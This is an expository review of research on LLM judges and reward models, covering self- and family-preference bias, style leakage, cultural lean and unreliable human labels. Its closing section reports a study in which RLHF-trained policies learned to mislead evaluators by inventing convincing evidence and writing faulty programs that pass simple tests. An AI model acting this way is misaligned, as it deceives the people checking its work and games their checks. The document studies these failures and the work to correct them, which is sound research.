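Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controlled for quality by having judges from different model families assess the same answers. The study used four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No model judged its own answers, so the study measures family preference without self-preference.

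A win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. If a judge chose different winners in the two orders, both answers got 0.5. The average support that judge family j gives candidate family c is then

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average score, a_j is how generously judge j scores overall, b_c is how highly the panel rates candidate c overall, and γ_jc is any extra support judge j gives candidate c. Family preference is the value of γ when the judge and candidate belong to the same family, written γ_ff. Each comparison splits one point between two candidates, so every judge's average is 0.5, which means μ is 0.5 and a_j is zero.

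The obvious test is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. In a table with a row for each judge, this means comparing cells within a row. The b terms sum to zero across a row, and so do the γ terms, so the other three cells fall short of 0.5 by an average of (b_f + γ_ff)/3. The difference is

4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

which mixes the family's quality with the judge's bias. The alternative is to stay in one candidate's column and compare the same-family judge with the other three judges. All four cells contain b_f, so it cancels and leaves

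4/3 × γ_ff

The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family's answers 7.6 points higher than the other three judges did. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, while the other judges also liked them and gave them 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other judges disliked them and gave them 0.421. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair if each judge's score for its own family is compared only with its average score for the other families. That average was 0.460 for the Qwen judge, 16 points below its score for Qwen, and 0.501 for the Yi judge, close to its score for Yi.

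| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 |

The overall lift was 6.7 points, but it might have been larger if the judges had been more consistent. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for Gemma. Each reversal counts as a tie, which hides any family preference on that pair. The order must have swayed some judges, because a judge that picked its preferred answer with a fixed probability p, regardless of order, would reverse itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. On pairs where the judges were consistent, the lift was 21 points, but those pairs are not a representative sample.

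Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human judgments. Two annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. The researchers could match 248 of these to all four judges. In a regression on those 248 pairs, the same-family coefficient was 0.370, so a family match raised the odds of a judge choosing an answer by about 45%. Adding the human verdict changed the coefficient to 0.382.

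This is weaker support than it seems. Every answer had one same-family judge and three others, whether or not people liked it, so human opinion was unrelated to the family match and controlling for it could hardly have changed the coefficient. It would be more useful to test whether the same-family judge or the other three came closer to the human verdict. Without that test, the 6.7 points could mean either that judges overrate answers from their own family or that they underrate answers from other families.

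### Other families and newer models

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did use people as the reference. Trained annotators and nine model judges scored 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + self bonus + family bonus

The self bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers from other models in its family. GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their families higher than the human ratings would predict, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but the self-bias was about as large as the 0.02-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between models were also small, with most averages between 0.90 and 1.

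The human scores measured quality imperfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28. Any quality they missed could be counted as part of the family bonus, which would make a strong family look biased. However, the result still held when the researchers replaced the human scores with ratings from unrelated judges. Llama judges showed no bias, which roughly fits Awuni and colleagues' finding that Llama had the smallest lift.

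More recent models still favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model wrote each one. Like Awuni and colleagues, Ansari's team compared different judges' assessments of the same answer.

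| Judge | Places higher it ranked its own answer than the other judges did | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

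The average bias was 1.22 places. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually ranked it near the top too, so its bias could not have been much larger. The Qwen models ranked themselves low, though not as low as the other judges did.

Judges also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, and Ansari and colleagues caution that they can't separate self-preference from family preference. But if judges had been neutral towards their sibling's answers, the average should have been about half their preference for their own. Judges therefore probably favoured their sibling's answers almost as much as their own. Because the physicians' review was incomplete, the study can't show whether the favoured answers were clinically worse.

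Eight of the 20 models tested in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) favoured their own answers, and nine favoured other models' answers. The models judged pairs of answers to which two other models had given nearly equal scores. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer regardless of which answer came first, and subtracted how often it chose a comparable answer by another model. The differences ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since the answers were matched using other models' scores, some of these differences may reflect a judge's disagreement with those scores.

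### Familiarity or self-recognition?

One explanation for the bias is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict, and models from the same family write in similar ways. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability as the probability each judge assigned to the tokens of each answer. On average, tokens in same-family answers were about twice as likely as tokens in other answers. Adding this measure to their regression reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a fall of 61%.

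Familiarity may not cause 61% of the bias, because something else, such as clear writing, could make an answer both predictable and well liked. Coefficients from logistic regressions with different variables are also not strictly comparable. A test of whether familiarity causes the bias would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed the rival explanation, self-recognition. It found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. But a distinctive style could make a summary both easier to recognise and more predictable to the model that wrote it, so familiarity would produce the same correlation. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary test with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries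 less than other models' inferior summaries.

Other results also count against self-recognition as the cause of the bias. Li and colleagues asked judges to identify answers from policies trained on the judges' own outputs. The judges did no better than chance, yet most favoured those answers. A small classifier could tell three such policies apart 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers slightly less when they could see which model had written each one, by 1.15 places compared with 1.24. If recognition caused the bias, naming the author should have strengthened it.

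Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections. Each model showed recognisable patterns in what it picked. But after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the models no longer favoured their own selections on average.

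Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own choices should seem familiar to it. However, all the selections came from the same prewritten sentences, so no model was judging its own wording, where familiarity should matter most.

They also found that labelling a selection as the judge's own, rather than another model's, raised its score by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made it, which familiarity can't explain. On balance, familiarity looks like the better explanation for bias in blind comparisons, while beliefs about authorship matter when the prompt says who wrote the answer.

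### When the teacher trains a relative

A fixed bonus for answers from the teacher's own family would cancel out if both answers in every pair came from the same policy, so it would not affect training. It matters when a dataset mixes answers from several models. The teacher would then choose its own family's answers more often than their quality justifies, and the policy would learn to write like those models.

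Familiarity does not cancel out in this way, because the teacher finds some of a policy's answers more predictable than others. Suppose its score for an answer includes a bonus of c × ln(p), where p is the probability that the teacher assigns to the answer. Under Lee and colleagues' training objective, with β at 0.05, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by

p^(19c)

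in addition to any effect of quality. If c is 0.05 and the teacher finds one of two equally good answers ten times as likely as the other, the odds of the policy writing that answer instead of the other rise about ninefold.

The formula predicts that a policy from another family would move towards the teacher's style. A policy from the teacher's own family already writes in a similar style, so it would concentrate on its most typical answers and become less varied. This effect could be strongest when the policy grades its own answers, as in DeepSeek-V4. None of these studies trained a policy to test these predictions.

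The closest experiment is Li and colleagues' study of leakage. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B, a model unrelated to either teacher, on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both teachers compare the two students. If each teacher preferred its own student 60% of the time, each student's win rate would average 50% across the two judges but be 10 points higher with its own teacher. The leakage score would then be 10/50, or 20%.

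| What the policy learned from | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | The teacher | 23.6% |
| Teacher's answers | Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Teacher's answers | A model from another series in the same family | 2.8% |
| Teacher's preference labels | The teacher | 5.2% |

Leakage was much weaker when the policy learned from preference labels than when it copied answers. Even the 5.2% may partly reflect the policy learning its labeller's preferences, which is the purpose of training. Leakage was also not universal, since the score for Mistral was about zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers.

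Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with human choices on pairs where one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the other answer than when they preferred the related model's answer. Its bias therefore made its labels match human ones less often, at least on these older models.

A judge from the same model family as the policy can also make training results look better. In *MatrixReward*, the policy and its judge were both Qwen models, so family preference could have raised the policy's scores against models from other families.

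### Mixed panels

On a panel with one judge from each family, every family has one judge that favours it. With Awuni and colleagues' average lift of 6.7 points, each family on a four-judge panel would gain only about 1.7 points. A model from a fifth family would still be at a disadvantage.

A panel in which a single judge shared a family with a candidate gave a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference can't explain all of this difference, because changing the judges changes some outcomes anyway. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

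For training, it makes sense to leave the policy's own family off the panel. For evaluation, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) similarly recommends reserving one model family for judging only, but warns that overlap in training data may preserve some of the bias. Panels also can't correct errors that most of their members share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Hiding the author

Hiding model names is easy and prevents the labelling effect that Chae and colleagues found. But Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that it does little to reduce the rest of the bias, since the style of each answer is still visible to the judge.

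Rewriting the answers hides more about which model wrote them. When Li and colleagues had another model remove stylistic features from the answers, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Chen and colleagues also reduced self-preference by having a model rewrite both answers in the same style. But paraphrasing did not help on Li and colleagues' pairs with human verdicts, where GPT-4's bias rose from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Rewriting also suits training poorly, because the model is supposed to learn tone and clarity, among other things, from the labels.

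Changes to the judge's instructions have had mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some models and made Qwen models worse. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% by having judges choose a separate winner for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Their baseline scored each answer on its own, so some of the improvement may come from comparing answers directly.

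### Correcting the scores

With enough human ratings, developers can estimate how much a judge overrates answers from its own model family and subtract that amount, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend. Li and colleagues got their best result from a similar correction. They used a separate set of examples to adjust GPT-4's scores, which reduced its bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, without human labels, to pull each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the average of the other judges' ratings. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers warn that the method could reinforce a bias most judges share.

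These corrections are better suited to ranking models than to training one. When both answers come from the same policy, subtracting a family bonus doesn't change the comparison, because both receive the same bonus. Developers would instead need to adjust for how predictable the teacher finds each answer, as length control adjusts for length. That adjustment could also penalise answers that are predictable because they are clear.

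## Whose culture and opinions do model labels reflect?

A teacher model can favour a point of view, just as it can favour responses from a particular model family. If people told an assistant that they were struggling with a loss, some would want an answer that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one. Neither preference is wrong, so a teacher's label can be judged only by whether it matches the preferences of particular people.

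The models researchers have tested mostly lean towards secular values and towards opinions common in the United States and other Western countries. Human labels can produce a similar lean, and replacing the labeller doesn't always remove it.

### Measuring the distance between opinions

Researchers can compare a model's survey answers with those of a country or group, or its labels with those of annotators from different places. Survey comparisons are easier because pollsters have already collected the human answers.

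They require a way to measure how far apart two sets of answers are. When the options have a natural order, a common choice is the Wasserstein distance. Number the options from 1 to N. The distance is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. It can't exceed N − 1, so

similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the adjacent option is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

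Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, give figures for a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. An Anthropic model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. With only two options, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the shares choosing one of them. Assuming that everyone else chose democracy, the results are:

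| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | Distance from the model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The model's answers matched the American majority view but still scored only 0.60, because they showed almost none of the disagreement found among Americans. A low score can therefore mean either that a model gives unusual answers or that it gives common answers more uniformly than people do.

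### What the first studies found

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) used this measure to compare nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 poll questions. Every group was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

Models trained only to predict text expressed opinions closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback expressed opinions closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. One of them, text-davinci-003, often put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its answers almost always expressed approval of Joe Biden. Its answers resembled a caricature of liberal opinion more than the range of views liberals hold.

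The lean roughly matched the crowdworkers OpenAI had described for an earlier project, who were mostly young and college-educated. Hardly any were over 65, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. But OpenAI had not disclosed who labelled the data for the models in the study, so the match is only suggestive.

Durmus and colleagues used 2,556 questions to extend the comparison to other countries. They measured similarity with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options. Their model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model's human labels came mainly from North Americans, but the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled. Its mostly English pretraining text may have mattered more.

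*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after alignment training. In one task, a model read a conversation from a guessing game and had to name the secret word. Before training, accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between American, Indian and Nigerian English. Training raised accuracy for all three dialects, but most for American English, and the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points. Nearly all of this widening came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference labels were used.

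The results for other languages were better. Training improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, even though developers had aimed to build English assistants. But on a second test, of question answering, all the chat models got worse in Bengali. One fine-tuning dataset was 13% non-English but contained only 71 Bengali examples.

Training moved the opinions of all four of the study's chat models towards American ones. Before training, Llama 2's opinions were 2.5 points more similar to Nigerians' than to Americans'. The chat version's were 3.5 points more similar to Americans'. Llama 2 Chat learned from human labels and the other three models from GPT-4's, so the shift is not limited to models trained on teacher labels. The models also differed in their other training data, so the results don't establish which kind of label moved opinions further.

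However, a model's survey answers may not predict the labels it gives. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models to endorse a general principle and then to choose in specific situations. In one example, a model says whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in jobs, then fills in "he" or "she" for a nurse. The share of choices that followed a principle differed between the general question and the specific cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Testing reward models and judges on the answers they reward is therefore safer than relying on their survey answers.

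### The opinions of reward models and judges

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score each possible answer to a survey question. To turn the scores into an opinion distribution, Elle gave each answer a probability of

exp(score) / Σ exp(scores of all the answers)

and compared the result with the answers of different groups. On questions from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with models, similarity to all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the reward model. The order in which groups matched was more stable. On American opinion polls, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, which is quite different from what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's models.

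Part of this pattern could come from the method. If a reward model gives four answers scores within 0.2 points of one another, each answer gets roughly a quarter of the probability. The reward model will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided, regardless of its views. Several reward models with this problem would also rank the groups in a similar order.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by having models choose between full answers. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that leaned towards opposite sides of a statement from the World Values Survey. The survey's results are often summarised on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy and quality of life).

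When given no information about the user, all six judges and reward models preferred answers that treated God as unimportant and showed little national pride. They differed more on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Overall, their choices fell on the secular side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other, as did 29% of the survey's roughly 94,000 respondents. The largest group, 41%, fell on the opposite side of both. The respondents did not choose between the same answers, though, and GPT-4o may have written the secular ones more persuasively.

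Changing the labels may not be enough to remove such a lean. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in values between reward models to the Llama and Gemma models they were built on. The researchers also trained their own reward models with the same preference data and settings, changing only the base model. Two developers who use the same labels could therefore still end up with reward models that favor different values.

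A reward model's opinions also don't always carry over to the policy. Ryan and colleagues tested the Starling reward model, which was trained on GPT-4's labels, on 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' favourability ratings in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the policy trained with that reward model ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues think this is because such questions were rare in training. If so, a teacher's cultural lean matters most on subjects that the training prompts cover.

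### Candidate answers that are too alike

Researchers can study whose preferences a teacher model misses only if they know who gave each human label. Many datasets don't include this information. Anthropic's HH-RLHF labels came from just 115 people, and the public version doesn't link each label to the person who gave it.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to fill this gap. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then talked with 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers encouraged them to raise subjects that mattered to them or divided their communities.

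Preferences in PRISM varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this may be chance, because rankings based on only 100 people were noisy. PRISM probably understates how much preferences vary worldwide, because all the participants spoke English and worked on the same crowdwork site.

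Even a dataset with varied labellers reveals little about their differences if the answers they choose between are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among a default answer from Llama and three curated answers, two leaning towards opposite values and one balanced.

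People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The models' range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, on average the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

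Any labeller, human or model, can only choose between the responses offered. Someone who wants a religious answer but has to choose between two secular ones may pick the warmer or longer one. The label is accurate but contains no information about their preference for a religious answer. A teacher could match that person on every such pair without sharing any of their values, so high agreement on ordinary preference data is weak evidence of cultural agreement.

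Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how the answers being compared affect training. They kept PRISM's prompts, varied only the answers, and had a GPT-4o judge always choose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. Policies fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, expressed the chosen value hardly more than the starting model did, and the judge preferred them to it only about half the time. When the answers came from one model told to write four responses representing "diverse values", the win rate rose to between 70% and 90%. The same judge chose the labels and graded the policies, but it did so in both conditions, so the answers must explain most of the difference.

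The researchers used this method, which they call negatively correlated sampling, to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so other researchers can see how opinions on a single prompt divide. The varied answers may help explain why its annotators, unlike those in older datasets, showed almost no overall preference for agreeable answers.

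### Labels in less-resourced languages

A teacher may also know less about some cultures or understand their languages less well. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested judges and reward models on ten cultures, each in its own language. The models had to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four. The best, Qwen3-235B, was right 76.5% of the time on average, from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. Models generally did worse, and differed more from one another, in languages with less training data. Questions about values were the hardest and questions about safety the easiest.

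The researchers produced the wrong answers by giving models mismatched cultural information. The test therefore measures whether a teacher recognises what suits a culture. A teacher needs this ability to give good labels, but having it doesn't show that the teacher would prefer what suits the culture. The scores do seem to matter for training. When the researchers trained policies with 17 reward models, the higher-scoring reward models produced policies that GPT-4o judged to be better on other cultural tests.

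The researchers also edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. Changing a key cultural fact should affect an answer's score, but rephrasing or translating the answer should not. The top-scoring reward models behaved this way, but in weaker ones the language and wording affected the score more than the fact did.

In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 models judge whether 5,000 Bangla social media comments were hateful, and in what way. Agreement with the human labels was often low. In one condition, GPT-4o mini had a kappa of 0.42. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. People also find it hard to agree on these comments, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from model errors. The models are now old, and there is little evidence on current ones, even though Bangla has well over 200 million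 speakers.

### Asking a teacher to answer as someone else

Telling the teacher which group's preferences to represent changes its labels, but doesn't necessarily make them more like that group's own labels.

Hasan and colleagues told models that they were, for example, a male or a female annotator, and counted any change in the label as bias. That makes sense if each comment has one correct label, but if women and men judge some comments differently, a teacher standing in for women should change its labels. The study had only one reference label per comment, so it can't show whether the changes matched anyone's views.

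Santurkar and colleagues prompted models to answer survey questions as members of 22 American groups, using the best of three kinds of prompt for each question. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the named group, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had represented worst were still represented less well than others.

Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country brought their model closer to that country's opinions on average, but the model could overshoot badly. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians chose it. Asking the questions in Russian did not make the model's answers closest to those of Russians.

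Reward models responded even less. Elle tried the same three kinds of prompt and found that most reward models matched a group better when the prompt didn't mention that group.

Detailed information about a user works better than the name of a group. Ghate and colleagues gave models about 200 statements of a user's values and a description of the style the user liked. The best model's accuracy at choosing the user's preferred answer rose from 42% to about 75%. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers kept only answer pairs that GPT-4.1 got right under those conditions.

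When one answer matched a user's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 points. A teacher given a persona prompt might therefore reward answers that adopt a group's preferred tone but express values the group doesn't share. Developers who use persona prompts would need to check the labels against those from real members of the group.

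### Small panels and pooled labels

Human labellers can be unrepresentative too. To simulate this, Kirk and colleagues drew panels of 10 to 100 PRISM participants, took each panel's highest-rated model as the choice for everyone, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that others liked less. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well.

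The average rating could also be higher even though some people were worse off. In the American sample, panels of 100 white people chose models that the population as a whole rated slightly higher than the models chosen by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off with them.

Recruiting a larger and more varied panel fixes sampling errors, but pooling the labels can still erase a minority's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer the secular answer to the message about loss, 30% prefer the religious one, and every label is accurate. Under Bradley–Terry, the secular answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, higher. If the starting model was equally likely to write either, the best possible policy under Lee and colleagues' objective favours the secular answer by

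(0.7 / 0.3)^(0.95 / 0.05)

which is about ten million to one. Real training stops well short of that, but nearly a third of people might still rarely see the kind of answer they wanted.

Choosing a teacher by its agreement rate makes the problem worse, because it favours teachers that ignore the minority. A teacher that always picks the secular answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A teacher that picks each answer in proportion to its popularity agrees only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

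If users mention their faith, a reward model can learn to score the religious answer higher for them, provided the training data include such messages and answers. If nothing in the message indicates their faith, a single answer has to serve both groups. Kirk and colleagues found a similar limit when people chose between whole models. Even the most popular model was American participants' first choice at most 45% of the time when it competed with up to three others.

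## Are human labels the right standard to depart from?

Even when a label comes from the right person, it may not show what that person wants. A vote records the answer someone picked in the time available, given what they knew and noticed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between what developers want (such as a correct answer), how people with limited time rate an answer, and how a reward model scores it. A reward model fitted to votes therefore approximates human ratings, which themselves approximate what developers want. When a teacher and a voter disagree, either could be further from what developers want.

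Votes are a sound standard only if labellers have preferences about the answers and the task records them accurately. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that both assumptions often fail. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. These people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

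### Votes that change

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored models' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, also out of 100. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 of 683 pairs inconsistent in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

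These figures probably overstate how often people change their minds. Only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts, and the same model wrote both answers in only 44. In PluriHarms, more than half of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that the researchers thought deserved different ratings.

The 44 exact repeats are more convincing. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because it is hard to imagine anyone having a strong preference about such content. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In one of these, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed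 balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common such changes are.

Wording also affected the ratings. PluriHarms has three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, and 16.7% of people's ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

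The paper's best-known figure is that leaving out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. It comes from a simulation with a different measure of inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

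They then repeatedly drew panels of five people from all the annotators, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The verdict differed from that of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts for the more consistent half and on 11 for the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

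The more consistent half also rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average, which the researchers interpret as a sign that unstable votes lean towards leniency. But a person can score as inconsistent on this measure without giving two answers to the same question. Suppose someone rates a question about how a school records grades at 10 and a request for pupils' personal details at 80. Both ratings are sensible, but the gap between them counts as inconsistency because both prompts belong to the privacy theme. Someone who rates both at 90 looks more consistent. Filtering may therefore have removed some discerning people and kept some strict ones. The simulation shows that verdicts from small panels depend on who is on them, but it doesn't show that the excluded votes were noise.

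Asking people the same question twice is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their "slightly better" votes were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" votes. Ordinary preference labels don't distinguish "slightly better" from "much better".

Overall preferences can be stable even when individual votes are noisy. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing adverts in answers, then repeatedly split the votes into random halves. The two halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. Averaging removes much of the noise, but an error that most voters share will appear in both halves.

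### Errors that people miss

Trusting a confident tone is one such error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either assertively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for mistakes. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

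| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many presumably didn't. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so they can't be sure that the assertive answers contained more errors than the cautious ones. But the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

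Overall ratings reflected accuracy even less. When a separate group scored answers from 1 to 5, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal did. Scores also correlated with how assertive an answer sounded (0.68), although this may be because better answers sound more assertive.

Wen and colleagues tested whether training can make errors harder to spot. One policy answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Another policy wrote programs, and students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

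| Task | Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's judgments on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

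People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Evaluators had an error rate of 58.5% on the reading task, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

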